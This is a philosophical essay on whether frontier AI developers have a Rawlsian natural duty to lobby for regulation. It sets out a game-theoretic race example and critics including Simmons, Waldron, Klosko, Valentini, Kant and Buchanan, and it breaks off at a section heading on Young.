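# The natural duty to create just institutions as grounds for AI developers to lobby for regulation

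## What the natural duty of justice is, and the competition it is applied to

The natural duty of justice is a moral requirement to support just institutions and to help create them where they are missing. Its best-known version is in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Rawls wrote chiefly about citizens, who should do their part under a just constitution even though they never agreed to it. The same duty may apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable. If it does, they may have to work for laws that restrain the competition among them.

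On 30 November 2026, the heads of two frontier AI developers published calls for limits on their own industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, sketched possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards for developers. Did they have a duty to do this, or was it optional, like a company's endowment of a museum?

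Whether AI developers have a duty to call for regulation affects how to judge a company that keeps quiet. The company has only missed a chance to do good if such calls are optional, but it has failed in a duty if they are required. If they are required, publishing an essay may not be enough to fulfil the duty. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman with his own bill to ban superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei's essay the same evening that "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

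### The wording of the duty

Rawls states the duty in section 19 of his book, and it has two parts. The supporting part requires people "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us". The creating part requires them to further just arrangements not yet established, "at least when this can be done without ...". *Natural duty of justice* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) quotes a later passage in the book, where Rawls words the creating part as a duty "to assist in the establishment of just arrangements when they do not exist". Because the duty is to assist, nobody has to create a missing institution alone, and someone who helped in earnest has not broken the duty if the effort fails.

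In section 19 Rawls applies the cost condition only to the duty to create just institutions, so a developer cannot use it to excuse disobeying a just law already in force, though it may use it to excuse not campaigning for a new one. The condition also bears on the question about Amodei and Altman. Rawls calls an act supererogatory when it is good to do but not required, and he adds that such acts would normally be required if they brought no loss or risk to the person who does them. A letter to Congress that takes a company's lawyers an afternoon could therefore be a duty, while the same letter could be supererogatory if it would ruin the company. Rawls doesn't say how much cost is too much. The words "at least" also leave open whether a heavier cost always ends the duty, although he says in the same section that considerable cost releases people from the natural duty to bring about a great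 good.

The duty is also limited to just arrangements. A developer does not fulfill it by campaigning for a rule designed to keep out smaller rivals, because such a rule is not just.

### Natural duties, obligations and the basic structure

Rawls uses "obligation" narrowly, for a requirement that arises from something a person has voluntarily done, such as making a promise, taking public office or accepting the benefits of a cooperative scheme. An institution's rules determine what the obligation requires, and the person normally owes it to the particular people who keep the scheme going. Rawls derives all obligations from his principle of fairness, which requires anyone who has voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just institution to do the share its rules assign. A natural duty applies without any such voluntary act. For example, people have a duty not to be cruel whether or not they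 have promised not to be. They owe natural duties to everyone, including people with whom they share no institutions.

The difference matters to developers because obligations of fairness apply only to institutions that already exist. Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. If that commitment amounts to a promise, Anthropic has an obligation to keep it. But the principle of fairness does not require Anthropic to press for a law that makes its rivals admit evaluators, unless it has promised to do that too. Without such a law, there are no rules to assign anyone a share. Rawls says that people who have done well out of a just system tend to acquire obligations that tie them more closely to it, which he describes as another sense of *noblesse oblige*. But these obligations are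 to the existing system. A requirement to add to it has to come from a natural duty or from some principle outside Rawls's theory.

The natural duty also differs from the duties of a job, such as a chief executive's duties to shareholders or a head of policy's task of putting the company's case. Mandle and Reidy explain that such duties do not necessarily have any moral force, since the position they attach to may not be defensible. A director who replies that her job is to look after the shareholders has therefore not yet shown that the natural duty does not apply to her company.

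Rawls's principles of justice are for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions taken together. He starts there because these institutions settle people's rights and shape their prospects from birth. His examples include the political constitution, competitive markets and private property in the means of production. He admits that the concept is vague at the edges and warns that his principles may not suit private associations. He also treats each society for the time being as closed off from others, and assumes for most of the book that everyone acts justly.

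A law on training AI models is narrower than a constitution, but it would still change the terms on which a market operates. Rawls counts correcting markets that cause public harms, such as pollution, among the essential tasks of law and government. His other two assumptions fit less well, because developers compete across borders, and a developer deciding whether to hold back while a rival continues can hardly assume that everyone is acting justly.

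### What counts as lobbying

Lobbying, in the sense relevant to this duty, is any attempt by a developer to influence which public rules exist, since paid contact with legislators is only one way new rules come about. It includes testimony, such as the 2023 statement to a Senate committee that Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) cites as an instance of Anthropic's advocacy for regulation. It also includes draft bills and outlines of bills, political spending on candidates or advertisements, and public advocacy, such as OpenAI's policy statement that technical work inside individual labs would not be enough.

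Ordinary usage is already this broad. *National Review* tagged Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, as "Lobbying", though the article reports only a published request for rules on all frontier companies. Terry says the request was received coolly outside Anthropic. The definition covers money spent to defeat a bill as well as money spent to pass one.

An agreement among companies differs from lobbying for regulation, because the companies ask no public authority for anything. It is doubtful whether the OpenAI post counts as lobbying. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes the post's two principles as a basis for shared industry standards, but Altman wrote on the same day that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

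### A race between two developers

An example with invented numbers shows one reason a developer might need a law in order to be careful, even though it could choose to be careful without one. Two developers each choose between racing and being careful, which means working more slowly and testing more. If both are careful, each gets 3 units of whatever the companies value. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The table gives one developer's result in this original case and in two variations on it.

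| Developer | Rival | Original case | Public penalty of 2 for racing | Racing against a careful rival pays 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Careful | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Careful | Races | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the original case, a developer with a careful rival gets 3 from care and 4 from racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 from care and 2 from racing. Racing is the dominant choice because it yields 1 more whatever the rival does, so a developer has reason to race even if it trusts its rival to be careful. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Rawls gives the standard version in section 42, where two prisoners each have sufficient reason to confess and so serve five years, though each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

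A developer that slows down alone drops from a payoff of 2 to 1, while its rival rises from 2 to 4 and has the same incentive to race as before. Now suppose that a public authority imposes a penalty of 2 on racing. Against a careful rival, a developer gets 3 from care and 2 from racing; against a racing rival, it gets 1 from care and 0 from racing. Care is now the dominant choice, as it would be under any penalty above 1. If both developers then choose care, neither incurs the penalty. A company that is racing can therefore ask for a penalty on racing without contradiction, because racing is its best choice while there is no rule, and a rule would raise its payoff from 2 to 3.

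The last column differs from the original case in one number. The payoff from racing against a careful rival is now 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a lead over competitors is worth less than people thought. A developer that expects its rival to be careful now does better to be careful too, by 3 to 2.5, while one that expects its rival to race still does better to race, by 2 to 1. Each developer wants to match the other, so the only difficulty is predicting what the other will do. If *p* is the probability a developer assigns to its rival being careful, the expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, for care and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*, for racing. Care is better when *p* is above two-thirds, so an inspection scheme or open record that raises *p* above that level is enough, without any penalty. In the original case, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2*p* for care and 2 + 2*p*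 for racing, so racing is better at every value of *p*.

Rawls draws the distinction between these two situations in section 42 and credits it to the economist Amartya Sen. The original case is an isolation problem, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, so only enforcement brings cooperation. The last column shows an assurance problem, in which each party would cooperate if sure of the others. Neither problem depends on bad character. Rawls argues that even just people can miss the general good when they decide in isolation from one another, so he dismisses as superficial the view that political rule exists only because people are selfish and unjust.

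He was less hopeful about assurance than the arithmetic might suggest. He thought that people can normally be reasonably sure of one another only under a binding rule that someone effectively enforces, since a large community cannot count on enough mutual trust. There are only a handful of developers, so audits and disclosure might do more to assure them, although commercial secrecy makes this harder.

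The developers' statements contain both diagnoses. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", which sounds like isolation, but he also claims that recruits and sometimes customers reward a company for responsible practices, and that this leads competitors to raise their standards. If that reward were worth more than 1 to a careful developer, it would have the same effect as the penalty. NDTV Profit reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, which fits assurance better. Both companies are interested parties, and neither account establishes which problem they face.

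The analysis is older than the present dispute. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, treated responsible development as a collective action problem and named five factors that make cooperation easier. Each has a counterpart in the example:

- High trust is a high value of *p*.
- Shared upside is the gain that both make from mutual care, the 3.
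- Low exposure means that the careful developer with a racing rival does not fall far, so that its 1 is not much worse than the alternatives.
- Low advantage means that racing against a careful rival brings little extra, as when the 4 becomes 2.5.
- Shared downside is the loss to both from mutual racing, so a lower number than 2 makes cooperation easier.

Askell and colleagues said they were analyzing the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They conceded that in AI the advantage might be weak or absent.

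The example has so far included only the two companies. Suppose that people outside them face an expected loss of 1 if both developers are careful and 10 if both race. A rule that moves both developers from racing to care then gains each of them 1 and spares outsiders a loss of 9. If the units are comparable, outsiders receive 9 of the 11 units gained, although the figures on which the developers act include none of outsiders' losses. The exact share depends on the numbers chosen, but outsiders receive most of the benefit as long as most of the harm from careless development falls on them.

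If mutual racing instead gave each developer 3.5, more than the 3 they get from mutual care, neither would want the rule. They would have no isolation problem, because racing would suit them both. But outsiders would still be better off by 9 with the rule. Rawls calls their loss from racing a public harm, meaning one that market prices don't reflect, and it is a reason for public rules even where developers are content to race. A developer that argues for regulation only because competition hurts the competitors leaves out the harm to outsiders, which is the larger part of the case.

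Whether AI developers owe it to anyone to lobby for regulation depends first on whether there is a natural duty of justice, in Rawls's version or another, and then on whether a company can have that duty. It also depends on the facts about competition in AI, who could complain if a developer did nothing, and how great a burden the developer must accept. The answers help determine which rules it should lobby for and by what means, and therefore whether it has done its part.

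## How Rawls argues for the duty, and what his critics object

In section 51 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that people would choose the natural duty of justice in the original position, an imagined situation in which they agree on principles for living together without knowing who they will be. They do not know whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not, so nobody can favor principles that suit his own case. Each wants to do well for himself and takes no interest in how the others fare. Rawls thinks that if people would choose a principle under fair conditions, we have reason to follow it.

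Most of Rawls's argument concerns obeying existing institutions, but a developer deciding whether to campaign for a new law needs an argument for creating institutions. Most of his critics also focus on obedience, so an objection can succeed against Rawls and still leave a developer with a duty to seek new rules.

### What the parties choose between

The parties agree on two principles for institutions before they turn to the duties of individuals. The first, which takes priority, guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities of wealth and power only where everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off group gains. Rawls then gives the parties a short list of principles for individuals, since he assumes they cannot examine every possible one. To save time, he discusses only one rival to his own, the principle of utility, under which each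 person must do whatever produces the greatest satisfaction overall.

Rawls rejects the principle of utility for individuals because it would clash with the principles for institutions that the parties have already agreed to. Under those principles, a legislator choosing which statute to support should favor the one that best satisfies them and urge others to do the same, but the principle of utility would require her to favor whichever statute produces the most satisfaction, which may be a different one. The simplest way to avoid this conflict is to base individuals' duty on the principles for institutions, so Rawls defines the natural duty of justice as a duty to support and further the arrangements that satisfy those principles.

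Rawls argues against limiting the duty to people who have accepted an institution's benefits or promised to follow its rules. The limit seems natural in a theory built on agreement, since it would let each person decide whether to take on the duty. But he says it would gain the parties nothing, because the first principle already guarantees everyone's liberties, and would make just institutions less stable.

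Even a just scheme that already works faces the same two difficulties as the race between developers. People may gain by cheating, and they may not do their part because they suspect that others are cheating. Rawls gives disarmament agreements as an example of the second difficulty and says that mutual fear can keep even just people permanently hostile. Public enforcement removes the temptation to cheat, and in a well-ordered society this also removes the suspicion.

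A duty that fell only on people who had accepted benefits would bring some of the suspicion back. Most people are born into their political system and never do anything that plainly counts as accepting it. Citizens would wonder whether their neighbors had the duty, or thought they had it, and the government might have to rely more on force. If a law required every frontier developer to admit inspectors, but only those that had welcomed the law's benefits had a moral duty to comply, each developer would have to guess which of its rivals thought they were exempt. Rawls concludes that the parties have no reason to run such risks and do best to choose a simple duty that everyone has and knows that others have.

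### Whether the argument covers missing institutions

The argument from stability gives little support to the duty to create just institutions, because an institution that does not yet exist has no stability to protect. Rawls also has the parties assume that everyone will comply strictly with the principles they choose, and if everyone did, there would soon be few just institutions left to create.

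The argument from contrary instructions gives more support for lobbying. Its example is a legislator considering a statute, and urging others to support a statute is close to lobbying. But the example shows only which side a person should take when she takes part in politics. A company that stayed out of politics would receive no contrary instructions, so the argument gives it no reason to get involved.

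Rawls's discussion of mutual aid, another natural duty, suggests a better argument. The parties adopt a duty to help people in need partly because the gain to the person in need far outweighs the loss to the helper. More importantly, everyone benefits from knowing that others would help, even people who never need it. The parties could reason in the same way about institutions. They do not know whether their society will have just institutions, and if it lacks them, they will want the people around them to help build some. Rawls does not spell out this argument for the duty to create just institutions, but it fits his theory and would explain the cost condition, since the parties would readily agree in advance to small burdens in return for large gains, but less readily as the burdens grow.

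Rawls words that condition more strictly in section 51 ("with little cost to ourselves") than in section 19 ("without too much cost"), and he does not explain the difference. A campaign that took a noticeable share of a developer's revenue might satisfy the section 19 wording but would hardly satisfy the stricter one. He also treats natural duties as holding other things equal, so another moral requirement may outweigh them, and he admits he does not know how to settle such conflicts in general. Even if the argument works, then, a developer's reason to seek just rules competes with its other duties, such as keeping its promises to investors.

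### Simmons and Waldron on being tied to an institution

The political philosopher A. John Simmons asked how a duty to support just institutions in general could tie anyone to one institution in particular. *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (Waldron, 1993) quotes his example. Some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, creates jobs and pays special unemployment benefits. It distributes all this justly and charges its members dues. It then expands eastward and bills Simmons. He is a philosopher and might benefit some day, but he thinks he owes nothing, because people cannot force an institution on him however just it is. If an institution applies only to people who have joined it or accepted its benefits, the duty to support it is no longer natural.

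Waldron pairs this with an objection from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A duty to support just institutions as such seems to bind a New Zealander to France as firmly as to New Zealand, so it cannot explain what is special about one's own country.

Waldron replies that a principle of justice can have a limited range. A father divides a cake equally among his five children, and a neighbor's child claims a slice too, saying everyone should get the same. The father can fairly refuse if the neighborhood's rule is that parents serve cake to their own children. Similarly, New Zealand's courts and welfare offices exist to do justice among the claims of people in New Zealand. Those people are insiders, who must keep to their fair shares and accept the institutions' rulings on what those shares are. A French citizen is normally an outsider, whose only duty to those institutions is not to undermine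 them.

Consent and benefits received cannot easily explain why outsiders have even this duty. In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbor. French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believe they urged their agents to lie in court. The officials had made New Zealand no promise and had probably received no benefits from its laws. Yet most people think that obstructing its courts was a further wrong, in addition to the bombing. Waldron concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

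Waldron argues that people owe an institution support only if it meets three conditions: it is just, it can do its job, and it is legitimate. By legitimate he means that there is good reason to recognize this organization rather than a rival as the one to do the job. Popular support is one such reason, and so is the fact that an organization is already in charge. The Montana institute fails the first condition. It treats its members justly, but Simmons has not shown that justice requires anyone to help philosophers. If the Montanans instead ran the only effective organization for homeless people, and homeless people had a right to more than the state gives them, Waldron says we might have to send a check. He concedes that this is uncomfortable and wonders how much of the discomfort comes from bad faith about justice.

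The tests are harder to pass than they look in the homeless example. A private standards body that billed every frontier developer for safety audits would have to show that justice requires the audits, that they work, and that no legislature or rival body has a better claim to organize them. A legislature passes the test of legitimacy more easily, so a developer has a reason to seek public rules instead of founding an institute.

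Simmons's objection mainly threatens the duty to obey, and a developer that asks for a new law is not claiming that it already owes obedience to some institution. *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice* (Klosko 1994) quotes a passage in which Simmons himself accepts a duty to "support and further just government", at least where this is no great burden. For someone seeking new rules, the remaining question is which legislature to approach. Waldron's account suggests starting where conflicts are most frequent and dangerous. Following Immanuel Kant, he treats any such settlement as provisional, to be extended as people's dealings spread. On that view, a national law on AI training would be a reasonable start, and developers that compete across borders would have reason to support wider rules later.

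Waldron also offers an argument, missing from section 51, for the part of the duty that requires creating just institutions. Rawls opens his book by comparing justice in institutions to truth in theories. Waldron finds the comparison misleading, because a person who proposes no theory has said nothing false, while people without institutions may still suffer injustice. He argues that it is therefore not enough to ensure that existing institutions are just. Pursuing justice requires coordination, and without a common authority even people of good faith will fight over what justice requires, so people must help set one up.

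Waldron gives the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick as an example of someone who would disagree. On Nozick's view, one person's right not to be attacked gives third parties no duty to restrain the attacker. The disagreement affects the case for seeking new rules, because a developer that agreed with Nozick could accept that it must not endanger the public and still deny that it must help stop other developers from doing so. Waldron replies by pointing to the evils of leaving people to fight over justice by themselves, but this will persuade only those who think that preventing injustice by others is partly their responsibility.

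Waldron considers only perfectly just institutions, and no AI law will be perfectly just. There is a separate dispute about how just an institution must be before people have to obey it, and *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice* (Walton 2022) is a recent contribution. Rawls holds that when a society's basic structure is reasonably just, people should treat even an unjust law as binding if the injustice stays within certain limits.

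### Klosko on the cost condition

George Klosko argues that Rawls's conclusion about obedience does not follow from the original position. The parties want to advance their own interests, so they will adopt a duty only if its benefits outweigh its burdens. Klosko calls a duty weak if it lapses when it becomes too burdensome, and strong if it does not. A weak duty to support just institutions would be useless to a state, which needs people to pay taxes and sometimes to risk their lives in war. A strong duty would meet the state's needs, but the parties would need a weighty reason to accept such a burden.

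Klosko bases a strong duty to obey the state on services that nobody can do without, such as public order and national defense. People then have a duty to obey only the state that provides them with these services, and they owe this duty to the fellow citizens whose efforts make the services possible. A duty owed only to fellow citizens is not natural in Rawls's sense, so Klosko concludes that a duty to obey cannot be both natural and strong enough to sustain a state.

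The cost condition is part of Klosko's evidence. He points out that Rawls never explains why it covers only the duty to create just institutions, and that another passage seems to put a similar limit on all natural duties. If that passage governs, a developer could cite cost as a reason not to obey a safety law, as well as a reason not to campaign for one. Klosko leaves the interpretation open. He suggests that the uneven wording may show some discomfort at treating creating and complying as one duty, and he thinks they need separate justifications.

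Klosko proposes a principle of fairness as the basis for the duty to obey. People who receive indispensable benefits from the joint sacrifices of others must make similar sacrifices, whether or not they asked for the benefits. Rawls had once defended a fair-play account of this duty but gave it up because most people simply receive law and order without accepting them in any real sense. Klosko replies that the parties in Rawls's original position would see no important difference between accepting a benefit everyone needs and merely receiving it.

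Klosko may be too quick to deny that a strong duty can be natural. Everyone has a duty to rescue people in danger, but only has to act for those within reach. Everyone could likewise have a duty to support whichever just institutions govern their own affairs, which is roughly Waldron's account of insiders. That would answer the objection about naturalness, but it wouldn't explain why self-interested parties should accept heavy burdens. Klosko notes that Waldron's article does not discuss this question.

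None of this counts against seeking new rules. Klosko says the duty to help create just institutions can bind everyone, because it cannot depend on benefits that no institution yet provides, and he is willing to call it natural. But he thinks the duty is weak. On his account, a developer that can ask Congress for a just and useful rule at modest expense has no general excuse for not asking, but it need not risk bankruptcy to get the rule.

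### Cohen and Murphy on persons and institutions

Rawls has separate principles for institutions and for individuals, and the natural duty of justice connects them. The philosophers G. A. Cohen, in "Where the Action Is" (1997), and Liam Murphy, in "Institutions and the Demands of Justice" (1998), deny that separate principles apply to institutions and persons. Laura Valentini, in "The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances" (2021), names both as dissenters from the common view that distributive justice, the fair division of resources and opportunities, applies first to institutions and to individuals only through them.

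Valentini gives the example of a society that taxes its rich too little. On the common view, which she shares, justice requires the rich to campaign for a better law, but not to hand over money on their own while the law stays as it is. If Cohen and Murphy are right, campaigning may not be enough, because the principle that condemns the tax system also applies to the conduct of the rich.

The same goes for a developer that lobbies for mandatory safety tests while skipping the tests itself. On the common view, it could say that justice requires it only to change the rules, though it might still violate another duty, such as the duty not to harm people. If the same principles apply to persons and institutions, justice governs its conduct directly. The developer would still have reason to lobby, since a law that covers every developer may achieve far more than one company's restraint. But lobbying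 would have no priority over other ways of serving justice, so a developer that could do more good by other means might have to use those instead. The case for obeying the law may be weakened more than the case for lobbying, if people should obey a law only so far as doing so serves justice.

### Valentini on institutions that fail or are missing

Valentini's own objection is directly relevant to developers because it concerns creating and reforming institutions more than obeying them. She compares three settings. Sweden Plus is an imaginary state that secures all its citizens' social and economic rights. The United Kingdom is a legitimate state that could do more for its citizens. She cites an official estimate that about 4.6 million people there are in persistent poverty. The Global Arena is the world as a whole, where no institution can secure everyone's rights.

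Citizens of Sweden Plus need only obey the law. For the other two settings, many philosophers rely on Rawls's duty to further just arrangements. They say that each person should do a fair share of reforming or building institutions, or more when lives are at stake. Valentini calls this use of the duty a "normative bridge" between what justice requires of institutions and what it requires of individuals. She argues that this connection exists in far fewer cases than people assume.

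Valentini's argument depends on a distinction between justice and beneficence. If Carl has paid Jenny's company to deliver his food, he has a right to the food and can demand it. If Jenny meets Carl as a hungry stranger while traveling, she may act wrongly by ignoring him, but the food is hers, so he can only ask for it and be grateful if she gives it. For Valentini, a duty is one of justice only if someone has a right to its performance and may rightfully have it enforced. How much is at stake affects how weighty a duty is but doesn't settle whether anyone can demand its performance.

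Valentini then considers reform when some people will not help. In her example, a university gives its teachers rigid duties and makes no provision for covering absent colleagues, so classes are missed and marks come late. Seventy percent of the staff campaign for better contracts and 30 percent do nothing. The 70 percent could succeed with some extra effort. Valentini thinks it would be good of them to make that effort, but that the students have no right to it. The students can complain about the university and the 30 percent, but not about the staff who have already done their share. It would be different if the staff's roles already included covering for one another. She suspects that British citizenship, too, includes no duty to make up for fellow citizens who shirk. On this view, if some developers refused to back a needed law, justice would not require the others to make an extra effort.

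Valentini holds that the more unjust a situation is because people do not comply, the less the natural duty of justice demands. Suppose John, a shopkeeper, is willing to put off refurbishing his shop and set aside some of his income for social reform, but about 70 percent of the population will not do their part. Reform needs a critical mass, and John can foresee that it will not get one. For Valentini, insisting on his contribution would be wasteful and unfair, so he may do nothing.

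She softens this in three ways:

- John's efforts must be foreseeably useless with a high degree of certainty. If he is in doubt he still has the duty, and unless the case is plainly hopeless he should at least show that he is willing to do his share, since otherwise everyone may stay passive because everyone else seems to be.
- People who helped to cause an injustice may have to campaign even without hope of success, if that is the most credible way to express regret.
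- Whatever John saves by not contributing to reform leaves him able to give more to people in need, and so increases what beneficence requires of him.

Valentini argues that the duty demands still less in the global arena. If Denmark failed to do its fair share of building just global institutions, justice would not require the United States to make up the shortfall, even if that took only slightly more than its own share. This is because states have no common institution whose roles include making up for one another's failures, and the United Nations is too loose an organization to count.

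When nearly everyone refuses to help, there may be no one who is responsible. Suppose a boulder traps a couple in a cave while a group of tourists picnics outside. The tourists could move the boulder together, but none of them is disposed to help, and they all know this. The couple survive with brain damage. Valentini calls the tourists bad moral agents but denies that any of them broke a duty to push, because pushing alone would have been pointless or harmful. She calls such a case a normative gap. An injustice in the United Kingdom can always be blamed on a capable state, but there may be no one to blame for a global injustice.

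When reforming an institution is plainly the best way to help people in need, beneficence can require much of the campaigning that justice does not. But if the duty is one of beneficence, the beneficiaries have no right to the campaigning, and forcing anyone to do it would be wrong in at least one respect, though perhaps justified overall.

Valentini's objection does more than the others to weaken the case for seeking new rules as a duty of justice, but it does not affect the duty to obey just institutions. Its effect on a developer depends on the setting. A country whose legislature could regulate AI but has not resembles her United Kingdom example. Competition between developers in different countries is closer to her Global Arena, where she expects the duty to have little force for anyone less influential than China or the United States.

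The exemption for useless effort fits a developer that slows down alone better than one that lobbies. Slowing down alone leaves a rival's incentives unchanged, while a law covering both developers would change them. The law needs a majority of legislators and can pass even if the rival objects. There are also few developers, so each has more influence than John has among millions of citizens. Anthropic and OpenAI are both calling for limits on the industry, so a third company could hardly be certain that its support would be wasted. Even if it were unsure whether its support would help, Valentini's first qualification would require it to show that it was willing.

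Her examples also concern poverty, which most of the people in them did little to cause, just as the tourists did not push the boulder. If a developer's own models add to a public danger, its efforts to reduce that danger are not simply a gift. Rawls lists the duty not to harm others separately from the duty to help them, and thinks the duty not to harm plausibly has more weight where the two are clearly distinct. Valentini requires those who helped to cause an injustice to campaign for reform even in some hopeless cases, but only as a way of expressing regret. If competition among developers does endanger the public, beneficence alone understates their responsibility.

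## Other arguments that people must build the institutions they lack

Someone who thinks the original position proves nothing, or who accepts Valentini's limits on the natural duty of justice, may still conclude that people must build the institutions they lack. Kant, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Iris Marion Young, and several writers on climate ethics reach that conclusion without Rawls's argument. They disagree about who has the duty and what creates it, so a developer may be exempt on one account and have a demanding duty on another.

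### Kant on living without a common judge

In sections 41 to 44 of his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), called *Science of Right* in an older English translation, Kant argues that people who cannot avoid living side by side must "pass from the state of nature into a juridical union". In a state of nature, people deal with one another but have no court to decide their disputes under public laws. They can still form marriages, households and other associations, but nobody has a duty to enter any of those. Kant holds that everyone who comes into contact with others, even unwillingly, does have a duty to enter a civil condition, meaning a life under public laws and courts.

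According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant starts from a single innate right to be free from constraint by other people's choices, so far as everyone else can have the same freedom. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) finds three ways a state of nature conflicts with rights. First, someone who claims a field imposes a duty on everyone else to keep off it, though nobody authorized him to do so. Second, people have no assurance that others will respect their possessions in return. Third, when neighbors disagree about a boundary, neither has the standing to decide for the other. A legislature can authorize claims in everyone's name, a police force can provide the assurance, and a court can settle the boundary.

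None of these problems depends on bad character. As Ripstein notes, Hobbes and Locke pointed to practical defects such as people's bias in their own favor. Kant thought that even well-disposed people would not be safe from one another, because each would do what seemed right to him whatever the others thought.

This adds to the example of the two developers, which assumed that both meant the same thing by being careful. Suppose one sincerely thinks a new model needs six months of testing, and the other sincerely thinks three weeks is enough. The payoffs don't determine who is right, and neither company has the standing to decide for the other or for the public. This problem remains even if racing has so few benefits that both want to be careful. It also remains if both would gain so much from racing that neither wants a rule, since Kant argues from everyone's freedom rather than from each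 party's gains.

A voluntary standards body would not solve the problem, because developers could join or leave it as they chose. A developer also could not expect a public rule to match its own idea of care. Kant gives the example of a borrowed cloak that someone steals from the borrower. By private reasoning, the borrower should bear the loss, since the owner agreed only to lend the cloak. A court would put the loss on the owner unless the borrower had expressly accepted the risk, because a judge cannot rely on guesses about what either of them had in mind. Similarly, an AI law would have to rely on things an inspector can check, such as test records, even where a company has good private reasons to think its model is safe.

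Kant's duty to enter the civil condition holds even when it is burdensome. People need not wait until someone has harmed them to act on it, and they may force others to enter with them. Kant says that those who insist on staying outside are "in the highest state of wrong", even though they do one another no injustice.

The duty applies much less clearly to an American company, which is already subject to a legislature and courts. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, take Kant to require a civil condition with a definite constitutional form, and the United States has one. Even if Congress has passed no law on training AI models, an injured person can still sue. Kant says that changes to a defective constitution should come from the sovereign, by reform. Citizens may publish their criticisms under what he calls the freedom of the pen. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of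 Philosophy describes this freedom as an authorization, so a company that says nothing has not obviously broken a duty.

The argument has more force across borders, where developers in different countries have no common court with power over them. Kant holds that nations also need a common legal order, and that national law is insecure without one. Nations would have to create that order, however. A company can urge its government to negotiate, but Kant does not clearly say that it must.

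Another difficulty is that the moral duty to leave the state of nature may depend on property rights. Vujeva argues in *Freedom, property rights and the state* that without them, Kant's argument from the innate right to freedom might yield only a rule of prudence. But the harms people fear most from careless AI development are injury and death, which are matters of innate right, not property. Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, reject the argument from property as well, saying that Kant's idea of provisional ownership, a claim to property that awaits confirmation by a state, is logically impossible.

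These objections count against Kant's attempt to derive the duty from reason alone. A developer that accepts a duty not to endanger people does not need that derivation. It can still learn from Kant that its own opinion about how much danger is acceptable has no authority over anyone else.

### Buchanan on protecting other people's rights

*Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (Buchanan 2002) defends a "Robust Natural Duty of Justice", which requires every person to help ensure that everyone has access to institutions that protect their basic human rights, provided the burden is not excessive. The duty arises when some people lack such institutions and others can help. It does not depend on whether they share a government or have harmed one another.

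Buchanan derives the duty from the principle that everyone is entitled to equal concern and respect. He adds a factual premise, that protecting people's basic rights requires institutions, and a moral premise, that respecting people as equals includes helping to protect their rights as well as not violating them. He defends the moral premise with an example in which someone is about to murder you and I could prevent it by signaling to a nearby policeman, at no risk or inconvenience to myself. If I did nothing, nobody would believe that I regarded you as an equal, even though I had not harmed you myself.

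Buchanan also argues from the importance of rights. We think it wrong to violate a basic right even when doing so would greatly benefit society. The interest behind the right must therefore be extremely important, and he finds it implausible that we have no duty at all to protect that interest from other people.

Buchanan calls Rawls's duty weaker because he takes it to cover only just institutions that already exist, overlooking the part about creating new ones. The two duties still differ, since Buchanan's extends to everyone in the world and aims to protect basic human rights, and he says explicitly that nobody has a right not to be coerced into fulfilling it.

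A libertarian would reply that helping to protect strangers' rights is charity rather than justice. Buchanan answers that this assumes what it needs to prove unless the libertarian can explain where charity ends and justice begins. In his view, if I could have protected people's basic rights without unacceptable sacrifice and did not, I wronged them, because I treated their most important interests as if they did not matter. Valentini's distinction between justice and beneficence provides such an explanation, and it implies fewer duties of justice than Buchanan's view does.

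Buchanan's argument is weakest where it moves from signaling to the policeman to building institutions. Signaling takes no effort and is almost sure to work, while a campaign for a new law costs money and may fail. A prohibition can also be stricter than the matching duty to help. People may not kill one person to save two, yet few think they must spend most of their income on preventing murders. Buchanan shows that people have some duty to protect others, but the condition about excessive cost leaves open how much they must do. Even a limited duty may be enough to require a developer to testify to a legislature if doing so takes only a few days' work.

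Whether the competition between the two developers triggers Buchanan's duty depends on what outsiders could lose. If they could lose only income, the missing rule may be a policy failure without leaving anyone's basic human rights unprotected. If they could die, the right to life is at stake. Even then, a government might do what Buchanan calls a credible job of protecting basic rights in general while leaving one danger unregulated. The greater that danger, the harder it is to say that people have the protection he describes.

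A simpler argument may be enough where the danger is physical. Buchanan discusses the philosopher Christopher Wellman, who holds that people have a duty of justice to protect others from peril when doing so is not excessively burdensome, and that the state may therefore coerce them for that purpose. Buchanan objects that peril in the ordinary sense would justify only a minimal state that keeps people physically safe. That objection is serious for a theory of the whole state, but much less so for a law whose only purpose is to prevent AI systems from killing people.

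### Young on contributing to an injustice

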